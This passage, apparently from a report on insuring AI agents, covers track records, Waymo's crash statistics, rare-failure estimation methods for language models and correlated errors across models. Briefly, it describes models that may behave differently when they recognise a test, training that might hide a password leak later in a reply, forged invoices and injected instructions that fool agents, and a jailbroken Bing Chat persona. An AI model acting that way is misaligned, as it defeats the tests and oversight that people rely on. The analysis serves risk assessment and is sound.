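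Strigini and Povyakalo have simple products in mind, so a whole language model is unlikely to justify a high P. The bank could more plausibly claim a high P for a short, readable program, like the retailer's refund limit, that blocks any payment to an account outside an approved list. The agent may still make mistakes, but they would cause a loss only if the program had a fault or the list had an error.

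A single relevant failure invalidates the argument, since a system that has failed can't be free of the fault. Strigini and Povyakalo consider this an advantage. When a supposedly flawless product fails, people normally withdraw it and look for the cause. The repaired product then needs a new prior.

### What have Waymo's driverless miles shown?

Driverless taxis are an unusually good test of a track record because an insurer has compared their claims with those of human drivers. The taxi company Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re first studied 3.8 million miles in San Francisco and Phoenix, in which the cars caused no bodily injury claims (Waymo, 2023). Their next study covered 25.3 million miles in four cities, with a human baseline of more than 500,000 claims over 200 billion miles (Waymo, 2024).

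Waymo's newest figures count crashes, regardless of fault, instead of claims. On its safety data page, Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026 and compares them with human driving on surface streets in the same areas, adjusted for where its cars drive most. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, also published a comparison in July 2026, limited to crashes that people would typically report to the police. Safe Home Alabama's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) summarises the Institute's comparison.

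| Study | Compared with | Reduction per mile |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss Re, 3.8 million miles | Human drivers' claims | 76% in property damage claims, 100% in bodily injury claims |
| Swiss Re, 25.3 million miles | All human-driven cars | 88% in property damage claims, 92% in bodily injury claims |
| Swiss Re, 25.3 million miles | Human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021 | 86% in property damage claims, 90% in bodily injury claims |
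| Waymo, 271.3 million miles | Human drivers in the same areas | 82% in injury crashes, 95% in crashes with a serious injury or death |
| Insurance Institute for Highway Safety | Human drivers in four cities | 68% in crashes of a kind people report |

Waymo's record is strong evidence that its cars cause fewer ordinary claims than human drivers. Over 25.3 million miles, they had nine property damage claims and two bodily injury claims, compared with about 75 and 25 expected from the human baseline. With only two injury claims, the 95% interval for the reduction in injury claims runs from roughly 71% to 99%, so an actuary could justify a large discount but not an exact one. The counts also don't show how much each claim cost.

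The crash data extend the evidence to serious injuries. Waymo's cars had about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with 58 expected from human drivers. But the result for a single city can be weak evidence. In Atlanta, Waymo reports a 100% reduction over 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would be expected to have about two such crashes over that distance, with about a 15% chance of having none.

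Waymo acknowledges that it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison of deaths alone. By Kalra and Paddock's estimate, showing a death rate at or below the 2013 national average would take 275 million miles without a death, slightly more than Waymo's 271.3 million. That average would also be a poor benchmark because it includes freeways, which Waymo's comparison excludes.

Waymo has also used simulation to study fatal crashes. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and put the Waymo system in each driver's place. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This method tests the system on rare, severe events without waiting for them to happen, but only on the kinds of fatal crashes that human drivers cause.

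An insurer of the whole fleet must also consider losses that human drivers could not cause, such as a faulty update that makes thousands of cars fail on the same day. For that risk, the number of updates is a better measure of experience than the number of miles. If a fleet had installed 100 updates without a fleet-wide failure, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 3% per update on the chance of such a failure, however far the cars had driven.

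### When the record describes a different agent

Waymo combines the miles from all its software releases, because splitting them by release would leave too few for reliable comparisons, and it reviews each new release separately before use. Insurers of language model agents face faster change. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* says the length of task that agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, and warns that an insurer's private claims data will quickly lose their value.

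If the supplier has replaced the version that performed 80,000 of the 100,000 clean tasks, the current version has performed only 20,000. The upper bound rises from 300 failures a year to 1,500. The actuary might give the older tasks partial weight, as in credibility theory, but would need some evidence that the two versions fail in similar ways. Littlewood and Strigini note that even a repair can introduce a new fault and make the system worse by any amount.

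A new version can be safer than the old one and still make a clean record less informative. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of being free of a fault and, if faulty, is certain to cause a loss within a year. One clean year then proves that it is sound. The supplier improves the agent so that a faulty one causes a loss in only half of all years. After a clean year, the chance of another is now:

(50% + 50% × 25%) / (50% + 50% × 50%) = 83%

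An insurer that reused its old assumptions for the better agent would put that chance at 100%.

Changes in use can have the same effect as a new version. Software that is reliable for one customer may be unreliable for another that sends it different inputs. If the retailer starts selling phones as well as sofas, its refund record may be a poor guide to disputes over cracked screens. A justified claim that a fault is absent holds up better than a failure rate when use changes. Strigini and Povyakalo point out that such a claim remains valid in a new setting, even if some inputs become far more common, provided that the range of inputs and the required responses stay the same.

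Attackers change the inputs on purpose. A forged invoice with a particular layout might appear once in 10 million ordinary payments, but a criminal who discovers that it fools the agent can send it every day. The agent's past record is then almost no guide to its new failure rate, which depends on how hard the trigger is to find and how much an attacker gains by using it. The 30 million test payments would help only if testers had searched for such triggers, or had come across one by chance and fixed the flaw.

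The rule of three also requires independent trials. If a tester makes 100 slightly reworded copies of each of 1,000 customer messages, the agent may pass or fail all the copies of a message together. If so, the 100,000 clean tasks provide only about as much evidence as 1,000 independent ones, and the upper bound for 10 million tasks a year rises from 300 failures to 30,000. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to cases where the assessor can't rule out such dependence.

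Finally, an agent may behave differently when it recognises a test. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning sometimes showed that it suspected a test in OpenAI's simulated tasks, though this alone doesn't show that it acted differently. Suppose a flawed version of the bank's agent misdirects money only when it believes a payment is real, and it recognises 95% of the test payments as tests. Only 1.5 million of the 30 million tests can then reveal the flaw, so a flawed agent has an 86% chance of passing them all instead of 5%. A pass lowers the expected loss only to about $530,000 instead of $125,000. Records from real payments avoid this problem, but the bank can collect them only while already exposed to the $100 million loss.

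## Can the frequency of failures never yet seen be estimated?

A clean test record puts an upper bound on an agent's failure rate, but the bound is the same whether the true rate is one in 100,000 or one in a billion. Researchers have tried to tell such rates apart by searching for inputs that cause the failure, or by extrapolating from values inside the model. The experiments that tried both on the same models come closest to comparing behavioural and internal evidence about a tail probability.

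Suppose a tester runs 65,536 random inputs. If the failure rate is one in 100,000, there is a 52% chance of seeing no failures. If it is one in a billion, the chance is 99.99%. Seeing no failures is therefore weak evidence for the lower rate, even though the two rates differ by a factor of 10,000. After zero failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1 in 22,000, whichever rate is true. Measuring a rate of one in a billion to within 20% would take about 100 failures, and so about 100 billion tests, which would cost $2 billion at the bank's 2 cents per test payment.

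### Searching for the failure or extrapolating to it

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared the two approaches on models with one, two or four layers, which were small enough for them to find the true probabilities. The inputs were random strings of tokens (words or parts of words) from eight distributions, such as English words or fragments of Python code. The rare event was the model choosing one particular token as its next output, which was harmless.

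Wu and Hilton ran each model on 4.3 billion inputs per distribution to measure the true rates. They picked up to 256 target tokens per distribution with rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method had about 65,536 runs of the model to estimate those rates.

Importance sampling tests the inputs most likely to cause the event, then corrects for having chosen them:

estimated rate = (1/n) × Σ p(x)/q(x)

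The sum runs over the tests that fail. Here n is the number of tests, p(x) is the probability of input x in ordinary use, and q(x) is its probability in the test. Suppose forged invoices make up one in a million of the bank's payments. The bank runs 1,000 test payments, half of them forged invoices, and its agent pays 50 of the forgeries. Forgeries were 500,000 times as common in the test as in practice, so the estimate is:

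50/1,000 × 1/500,000 = 1 in 10 million

The bank needed 1,000 tests instead of tens of millions. But if the agent also fails on a kind of payment the testers left out, the estimate is too low.

Wu and Hilton tried two ways of choosing the inputs. One makes each token more or less likely according to how strongly it pushes the model towards the target output. The other changes an input step by step, so it can find tokens that push the model towards that output only when they appear together.

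Activation extrapolation can estimate how often a failure occurs without finding one. The simpler of its two versions fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the leading token's score, and estimates how often the gap closes. The better version splits the model's internal activity on each input into a part that points towards the target token and the rest, then pairs every first part with every second part, so 65,536 inputs give 4.3 billion artificial cases. This works only if the two parts vary independently. A flood modeller who paired every recorded tide with every recorded storm surge would make the same assumption, and would underestimate floods if surges tended to arrive at high tide.

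To grade the estimates, Wu and Hilton used a penalty that depends only on the ratio of the true rate p to the estimate q:

penalty = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

In the table, the average penalty is 6.70 for an estimate ten times too low, compared with 1.40 for one ten times too high.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same estimate for every target | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve fitted to the score gap | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
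| Recombined internal activity | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Search, each token separately | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Search, combinations of tokens | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The searches did best at every size. Recombining internal activity was better than guessing, but taking more samples didn't make it as good as the searches, which suggests that the independence assumption was wrong.

Wu and Hilton still saw a reason to pursue methods that use a model's internals. If a model computed a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody could find an input that gave a chosen output, but anyone could estimate that output's probability by treating the hash as random. An insurer would have a similar problem with a flaw whose trigger was too well hidden to find.

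### Has internal evidence caught up?

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, July 2026) uses the same benchmark with a new internal method and a new penalty. The method starts with 2,000 samples of internal activity and keeps the 40% that come closest to producing the target token. It copies these until there are 2,000 again, varies them at random without letting any fall below the cutoff, and repeats the process. Each round multiplies the estimated probability by 0.4, so about 23 rounds reach one in a billion.

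When a search finds no failure, its estimated rate is zero and the old penalty is infinite. Wu and Hilton avoided this by adjusting every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates, which nobody would know for a real product. Parulekar and Liu's new penalty stays finite at zero, and the user can choose how much more heavily to penalize underestimates than overestimates. The first three columns of the next table penalize the two about equally. The last column uses nearly the old penalty, so its figures are not comparable with the others.

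| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | 4 layers, underestimates cost more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated selection of internal activity | 17 | 51 | 28 | 4,500 |
| Recombined internal activity | 67 | 54 | 47 | 860 |
| Search, each token separately | 225 | 443 | 707 | 538,000 |
| Search, combinations of tokens | 456 | 453 | 380 | 279,000 |

Both internal methods, including the recombination method that lost in 2024, now beat both searches. Parulekar and Liu had corrected an error in the recombination method's code, but the treatment of zeros probably matters more. An actuary wouldn't price a policy on a failure rate of zero, so someone would have to replace the zeros with a judgement. The 2024 results suggest that search estimates are quite informative once someone has replaced the zeros well. Internal evidence therefore leads on this benchmark when nobody corrects the raw estimates,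 but the results don't show that it has overtaken search in general.

The choice between the two internal methods depends on which kind of mistake is worse. Recombination usually estimates too high, which helps when underestimates would do more harm. The new method is less biased but more erratic, and takes 300 to 400 times as long. Its advantage is also less consistent when Parulekar and Liu exclude the rarest targets, whose "true" rates are based on only a few observed events.

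The new method also depends heavily on an assumption about the tail. In a check on 12 targets from the hardest distribution, Parulekar and Liu modeled the internal activity with a normal curve, and 11 of the estimates were at least 1,000 times too low. With the thicker-tailed curve they normally use, only one was. The method can also count extreme patterns of activity that no actual text would produce. Parulekar and Liu recommend treating its estimates as diagnostic evidence, not guarantees.

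### Using the inside of a model to steer the tests

On larger models, internal access has helped most by making behavioural tests more efficient. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a model gives a harmful answer when it receives the same request repeatedly. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it answered each once with its most likely wording. Over 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests.

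To estimate such rates with fewer samples, they compared the model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples and added the difference to its activity while it wrote, which made harmful answers far more common. They then weighted each answer by how much less likely the original model was to write it, as in importance sampling. This matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate a rate of about one in 10,000.

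This method uses the model's internal activity only to guide the search, and the estimate still comes from counting outputs. An insurer could use the method without understanding the model's circuits, but someone would need access to its weights.

Angell and colleagues also found that harmless rewording can change the rate of harmful answers by several orders of magnitude. The model Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of answering one request harmfully, but a 19% chance for the worst of 25 rewordings. An accurate rate for one test message may therefore poorly predict the rate when thousands of customers make the same request in their own words.

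### Extrapolating from the riskiest test messages

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to forecast from a small test to a large deployment. For each test query they measure the probability p that the model will show some unwanted behaviour, even if it doesn't show it in the test. This is a kind of near-miss record that includes how near each miss was. They convert p into a score:

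ψ = −log(−log p)

Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large observations, suggests that for many distributions the logarithm of this share is close to a straight line in the upper tail:

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

The slope a is negative, because fewer queries have higher scores. One query in n exceeds the score Q(n), so log(1/n) = aQ(n) + b, which rearranges to:

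Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a

Jones and colleagues call this the Gumbel-tail method, after one of the standard extreme value distributions. They fit the line to the ten highest scores.

Suppose the retailer wants to know how often its agent will promise a lifetime warranty that the retailer doesn't offer. It measures the probability of that promise for 1,000 test messages. One message in 100 has at least a 0.01% chance of producing the promise, and one in 1,000 has at least a 0.1% chance. For illustration, a line through just these two points has a = −8.00 and b = −22.38, which gives the last three rows.

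| One message in | −log p | Score ψ | Chance of the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 9.21 | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 6.91 | −1.93 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 5.18 | −1.64 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 3.89 | −1.36 | 2.0% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 2.91 | −1.07 | 5.4% |

The riskiest of a million messages therefore has about a 5% chance of producing the promise. An insurer cares more about the total, and if the line describes all the messages, adding up their probabilities gives about 7.6 false promises per million messages, or roughly $30,000 at $4,000 each. About 2.9 of the 7.6 come from messages riskier than any the retailer would expect to see in its test. If the retailer only ran the 1,000 messages once, it would almost certainly see no false promises, and the rule of three would then give an upper limit of 3,000 per million.

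Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on Claude models. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast results for up to 90,000 queries, or up to 500,000 when forecasting the chance of at least one harmful output. They compared it with a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, so ordinary queries determine its tail. The table shows the average errors as the factor by which forecasts were typically off.

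| Forecast | Gumbel-tail error | Log-normal error |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of a harmful output on any query | 50 times | 230 times |
| Share of queries likely to produce a harmful keyword | 6 times | 4,500 times |
| Chance of at least one harmful output | 19 times | 330 times |
| Share of instructions that make the model choose a misaligned action | 11 times | 12,500 times |

The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal. It is clearly the better method, but its forecasts were typically off by a factor of 50, which is still a large error when setting a price. On multiple-choice questions about misaligned actions, where the probabilities were much higher, its forecasts of the highest probability were typically within about 15%.

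Actuaries do something similar with large claims. They often fit a separate curve to claims above a threshold, because a curve fitted to all claims mostly describes the small ones. A simple version, the Pareto distribution, assumes that the share of large claims exceeding x is (x/u)^(−α), where u is the threshold. Suppose an insurer has had ten claims above $1 million in ten years. It should expect a claim above $10 million once in 100 years if α is 2, but once in 32 years if α is 1.5. Ten claims are hardly enough to tell which value is right, and the slope of the Gumbel line is similarly uncertain when it is estimated from ten high scores.

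But the actuary's curve extrapolates the dollar size of claims, while the Gumbel line extrapolates the probability of an output, so the retailer's forecast would be the same whether each false promise cost $4 or $4,000.

### When the straight line fails

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the Gumbel-tail method on real users' prompts marked as toxic. They forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

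They trace the error to three causes. Chance variation in the test usually makes a forecast based on the top ten scores too high. A curved tail can make it too high or too low. If the test lacks a rare, risky kind of input, the forecast tends to be too low. This last cause may explain why Jones and colleagues had fewer underestimates, since they generated most of their queries about each dangerous substance from a single template, whereas real users write many kinds of prompt.

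In the retailer's case, suppose one customer message in 10,000 includes a screenshot of another shop's warranty, and the agent makes the false promise half the time it sees one. A test of 1,000 messages has a 90% chance of containing no such screenshot, in which case the forecast would stay at 7.6 false promises per million messages. The real number would be about 58 per million, and the cost about $230,000 instead of $30,000. No curve fitted to the other messages could reveal this gap. An explanation might reveal it if an attribution or a chain of thought showed that the agent copies terms from documents in the conversation, because testers would then know to include screenshots.

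The method also assumes that test queries come from the same distribution as real ones. Jones and colleagues did not study changes in that distribution, and they warn that attackers may adapt. Schwarzer and Niekum simulated one in a game where users try to extract a password from a model. Testing only the mildest prompts more than quadrupled the squared forecast error. Schwarzer and Niekum also prove that two distributions can be almost identical by standard measures but differ by any amount far enough into the tail.

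They train the model until its tail is easier to forecast. This cut the squared error by a factor of about 60 in the password game, and a gentler version cut it by a factor of 3.2 on the toxic prompts. An insurer could welcome such a model but should test it with a different score, because training can lower the measured risk without making the model safer. For example, the model might learn to leak the password later in its reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this in a 4-billion-parameter model and found no leaks in 8,064 longer replies, compared with 388 before training.

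The event also needs a precise definition. Jones and colleagues mostly forecast the probability of one exact sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but leaves out replies that give the same information in different words. When they counted any reply that contained a keyword, their forecasts remained fairly accurate, but they needed 100 to 500 replies per query. Angell and colleagues used another model to judge which replies were harmful, and they acknowledge that such judges make mistakes. For events this rare, false alarms can far outnumber real failures, as they did for the monitor of the retailer's agent.

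### From the probability of an output to a loss in money

These methods estimate only one of the numbers an insurer needs:

expected loss = exposure × chance of the output × chance that nothing stops it × chance that the money is lost for good × severity

In the earlier example, the bank's agent misread an account number once in 10 million payments and a separate check caught nine in ten of those errors, so the expected loss was about $1 million a year. If the bank recovers the money half the time, the expected loss falls to $500,000.

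The last three factors depend on the bank's controls, the courts and the size of its payments, so the bank and its insurer must estimate them from other evidence. The output is also harder to define than in the experiments, most of which cover a single token or a single reply, because a payment agent may read several documents and call several tools before it sends money. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) offers methods for whole passages of text, but Angell and colleagues note that its experiments measured readability, not harm.

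Even if the other factors are known, the insurer has to allow for error in the estimated rate. Suppose the true rate is equally likely to be a tenth of the estimate, equal to it or ten times as high. The expected loss is then the average of $50,000, $500,000 and $5 million, which is $1.85 million. An insurer that used the estimate directly would expect a loss of only $500,000 and set its price far too low, even though the estimate is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low.

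## Can an explanation show whether many policyholders will lose at once?

If an insurer covers 1,000 similar agents, its expected loss is 1,000 times the expected loss for one. The spread of the total also depends on whether the agents tend to fail in the same year. For n similar policies, each with variance s² and with correlation r between any two:

variance of the total = ns² × [1 + (n − 1)r]

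If the policies are independent, r is zero and the bracket equals 1. With 1,000 policies and r = 0.01, the bracket is 10.99, so the standard deviation is about 3.3 times as large. Nobody would notice a correlation of 0.01 by comparing two policyholders, but it reduces the insurer's diversification to that of 91 independent policies. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of policies would give only as much diversification as 100 independent ones.

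The correlation still doesn't determine how bad the worst years are. Suppose each of the 1,000 agents has a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million loss, so the expected total is $10 million a year. The last three rows of the table all have r = 0.01 and a standard deviation of about $10.4 million.

| How the losses are linked | Ordinary year | Bad year | Once-in-200-years loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not linked | $10 million | None | $19 million |
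| Conditions are good or bad at random | Almost nothing | $20 million, every second year | $31 million |
| A shared fault hits about a tenth of agents | $9 million | $109 million, once in 100 years | $109 million |
| A shared fault hits every agent | $10 million | $1 billion, once in 10,000 years | $19 million |

An actuary who knew only the average loss and the correlation could not tell these three portfolios apart. Chen (2026) proves the general point for language models in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, showing that with three or more models, figures for each pair cannot determine how often all of them fail together. To estimate the tail, the actuary needs to know what links the losses.

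### How AI losses become linked

The most obvious link between policyholders' losses is a shared supplier. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* cites figures that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply the models for more than 80% of deployments, and that three cloud companies supply roughly 60% of the computing that agents run on. If each policyholder uses one model provider, two policyholders picked at random have at least a 21% chance of sharing Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

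A supplier can cause losses at all its customers with one update. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many machines by hand. Parametrix, a company that models such outages, estimated the direct cost to Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft at $5.4 billion and expected insurance to cover 10% to 20% of it.

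An AI provider can also change how its model behaves without causing a crash. In 2025, OpenAI made GPT-4o more flattering, then reversed the change a week later. A model can also become unavailable. Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum's *AI Catastrophe Risk*, a framework from the risk-modelling company CyberCube, describes how the US government forced Claude Fable 5 offline three days after its release in June 2026, the first time it had forced the shutdown of a consumer AI model. The model returned on 1 July.

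Agents can share a weakness even if they come from different suppliers. Researchers have demonstrated malicious instructions that spread from one agent to another, though *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports no known major loss from them. Agents can also influence each other through what they read. In 2023, users got Microsoft's Bing Chat to play an evil character and posted the results online. The chatbot then found those posts in its searches, which made the character easier to bring out again.

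Many developers keep a second provider's model ready in case the first one fails. That helps in an outage, but a wrong refund doesn't look like an outage, so nothing would switch the retailer's agent to its backup. The backup might also make the same mistake.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Different language models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined multiple-choice answers from more than 350 models. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time in one dataset, compared with 33% expected by chance. In another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, as did accurate models with different makers and designs.

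*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured how often models made the same errors when judging which of two answers was better. Errors by leading models from different providers had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and a model with public weights was only 0.07. An insurer that diversifies across the best providers may therefore reduce its risk less than it hopes.

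Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to classify 1,000 pairs of sentences. All nine were wrong on 51 of the pairs, when fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. By the same formula that reduced 1,000 policies to 91, the nine models are equivalent to about two independent models.

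Chen's experiment covers 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 were wrong on the same 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%. With only 17 shared failures, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from 3.0% to 8.1%. A standard formula based on the average correlation between pairs predicted 2.1%. The formula was accurate for two models but became less accurate as Chen added more, so an insurer that studies a few pairs of policyholders and extrapolates to thousands could underestimate how often they will all lose at once.

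Whether models fail together also depends on the kind of task. Chen gave models the same 79 science questions with and without answer options. There was no sign of a question that every model got wrong with options, but every model got the same ten wrong without them. Agents mostly do open-ended work, so the result without options is probably the better guide to their shared failures.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, question how to interpret such agreement. Two unrelated models will both do badly on hard questions, and when the researchers allowed for difficulty, most of the excess correlation in Kim and colleagues' data disappeared. But this adjustment can hide a shared flaw. When they compared only OpenAI's models, the excess correlation also disappeared, because a mistake that all of the models make looks like a hard question. It reappeared when they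 added other companies' models.

An insurer has to pay whether its policyholders' agents failed because the task was hard or because they share a flaw. But none of these experiments measures the r in the insurer's formula, because r concerns losses in the same year, and two agents that mishandle the same unusual complaint may receive it years apart. A shared flaw leads to losses in the same year when the agents receive the same input at once, as they might if a criminal sent many banks' agents a forged invoice that fooled them.

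### Records that look independent until the fault appears

In the portfolio where a shared fault causes a $109 million loss once in 100 years, there is a 90% chance that ten years of claims include no such loss. The claims would then look independent, because they were independent during those years. Ten years without such a loss are therefore only weak evidence against a shared fault, with a likelihood ratio of 0.90 for a fault versus no fault.

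Knowing the mechanism could reveal a shared risk much better than records of past crashes. CrowdStrike's investigation found that one part of its software expected 21 pieces of information while another supplied only 20. The mismatch caused no crashes for months because earlier updates had never used the 21st. Crash-free records from millions of separate computers were therefore almost no help in judging the danger, but an engineer who had noticed the mismatch could have known that every Windows machine with that version had it.

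The same reasoning might apply to a language model. If examiners find a mechanism in the base model that makes it obey instructions in invoices, and the fault disappears when they disable that mechanism, every agent built on the model may have the fault. If the fault comes from one retailer's instructions, which wrongly give customers 45 days to return a sofa, other retailers' agents won't have it unless those retailers copied the instructions. This is an argument, not an experimental result. Further training or a filter may remove the fault from some policyholders' agents, so the examiners would still have to test the agents.

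Testing a fault's trigger on other companies' agents may show whether the fault is shared, even if nobody has identified the circuit behind it. Suppose the actuary puts the chance that a newly found fault is shared at 20%, and examiners try its trigger on five other retailers' agents. Each agent has a 90% chance of failing if the fault is shared and a 5% chance if it is local. Even if only three of the five fail, the likelihood ratio is about 65 and the chance of a shared fault rises to 94%. Internal evidence would therefore be most useful before anyone knows the trigger, or for predicting which other inputs set off the same mechanism.

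*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives some direct evidence on internal readings, though for a narrower question. The researchers had pairs of models, drawn from 15 with public weights, judge whether statements were true. Both models accepted the same false statement 13.3% of the time according to their written answers, and 9.1% according to probes of their internal activity. The rate was lower with probes because they were more accurate. Their errors were still at least as correlated as those of the written answers (0.28 compared with 0.25).

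This matters for a bank that uses one model to check another. If the two have error rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation ρ, then:

chance that both are wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

If two models each accept 10% of forged invoices, both will accept the same forged invoice 1% of the time if their errors are independent, and 3.5% of the time if their errors have a correlation of 0.28. In the experiment, choosing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with one type of probe, but the rate of shared mistakes fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, the rate of shared mistakes rose slightly.

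Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector to find shared mistakes among the statements that both models accepted. It ranked a shared mistake above a correct agreement 82% of the time on familiar kinds of data, but only about 65% of the time on new datasets. Guessing would give 50%. A detector that used only one model's internal activity did as well as one that used both models' activity, so the experiment gives little evidence that comparing two models' internals reveals what they have in common.

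*When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) shows that comparing two systems' outputs can't reveal an error they share, because the error cancels out when one answer is subtracted from the other. An insurer can find some shared errors by testing each system with pairs of contradictory statements, such as "this return is within the deadline" and "this return is past the deadline". A system that accepts both must be wrong about one, even if the insurer doesn't know which. Depending on the dataset, this check exposed 30% to 78% of the shared mistakes in the written answers that Gorbett and colleagues tested. It misses any case where both systems confidently choose the wrong statement.

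If the same mistaken rule begins to appear in the written reasoning of agents at many unrelated retailers, that could be another sign that many policyholders may lose at once. But a monitor built on the same model may fail to flag the rule because it makes the same mistake. Matching feature attributions would be weaker evidence, because agents that behave differently can have identical attributions.

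Track records become more useful when an insurer pools them and notes which model version was running. Suppose 1,000 retailers average one near miss a week each. If the near misses are independent, the weekly total will be about 1,000, with a standard deviation of 32. The insurer would easily notice a rise to 1,300 in the week after an update, although no single retailer could tell that its average had risen from 1 to 1.3. The insurer would learn that the agents' extra near misses share a cause, but not what the cause is, and could warn its policyholders before a large loss. This works only if the fault produces small mistakes as well as large losses.

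### Scenario models

Because there is no record of large shared AI losses to extrapolate from, insurers can borrow a method from cyber insurance and start with an imagined event. A modeller estimates how many policyholders it would reach and what each would lose. Suppose a provider releases a faulty update. Of 1,000 policyholders, 40% use that provider, half of those adopt the new version before anyone notices the fault, and 30% of the adopters lose an average of $500,000:

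1,000 × 40% × 50% × 30% × $500,000 = $30 million

An explanation could change these numbers. If examiners show that the fault costs money only where an agent can issue refunds without approval, and only 10% of the adopters allow that, the loss falls to $10 million. The modeller would still have to judge how often such an update is likely to happen.

Laux and colleagues group possible events into six families, including wrong outputs, wrong decisions by agents, attacks and failures in the AI supply chain, but they don't attach loss amounts to them. They also note that a scan from outside can show that a company uses Claude, but not easily what for. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* says nobody systematically tracks how many agents depend on the same providers, tools and data sources, so even the 40% in this example would be partly a guess.

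Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, explain why hurricane methods don't transfer easily to AI risk. A named storm begins outside the insured businesses and instruments can measure its strength, but a faulty model has no obvious scale of severity. The lack of a scale also makes it hard to sell the risk to investors through catastrophe bonds, which often pay out when a measured quantity crosses a threshold. The length of a provider's outage may be easy to measure, but it may have little to do with insured losses.

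### When do many claims count as one event?

After a shared failure, the explanation of its cause can determine how much of the loss the insurer pays. Many policies apply a deductible and a limit to each event, and contain an aggregation clause that treats related claims as a single event. Suppose the retailer's policy has a $10,000 deductible and a $1 million limit per event, and the retailer's agent wrongly issues 600 refunds of $4,000. The insurer pays nothing if the refunds count as 600 events, because each is below the deductible, but $1 million if they count as one. Aggregation can also reduce what the insurer pays. If the agent misdirects ten payments of $500,000, the insurer pays $4.9 million if they count as ten events but only $1 million if they count as one.

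The same question arises between an insurer and its reinsurer. A reinsurer that covers losses above $20 million from any one event would pay $89 million for the $109 million year in the first table if the shared fault counts as the event, and nothing if each policyholder's loss counts as a separate event. After the attacks of September 11, billions of dollars depended on whether the destruction of the two World Trade Center towers was one event or two.

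Courts often judge whether losses are related by how close together they were in time and place, which doesn't work well for software. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that policies specify what makes AI losses related, such as whether similar false statements caused by one bad dataset count as a single loss. A claims investigator could rerun the same inputs on the base model without the policyholder's software and check whether the failure recurs. The report also discusses examining the model's internal activity, but describes this as unlikely to be practical soon because researchers disagree about how reliable the tools are and providers would have to reveal trade secrets.

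The policyholder, insurer and reinsurer may each gain from a different account of the cause. A policy could reduce disputes by specifying the test in advance. For example, it could treat claims as one event if the same model version fails on all of the inputs when run without any policyholder's own instructions.

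## What evidence do insurers of AI systems use, and can they check it?

Most insurers that might have to pay for an AI agent's mistakes have not priced them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that, as of March 2026, more than 90% of the industry's exposure to AI agents was in policies that don't mention AI. If the retailer has an ordinary liability policy that doesn't mention AI, its insurer could owe money for the agent's false promises without having asked whether the retailer uses an agent.

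### Insurers that exclude AI losses, cover them or stay silent

*RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (Hinton, 2026) reports that the research organisation RAND read insurers' regulatory filings and found that some insurers exclude AI losses, some cover them and the largest group has taken no position. Berkley, for example, filed an exclusion for every aspect of AI in its specialty policies. Munich Re sells cover for AI losses, as do smaller specialists such as Armilla and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). RAND inferred the group with no position by elimination, and it has no data on how many insurers have adopted the standard exclusions introduced in January 2026.

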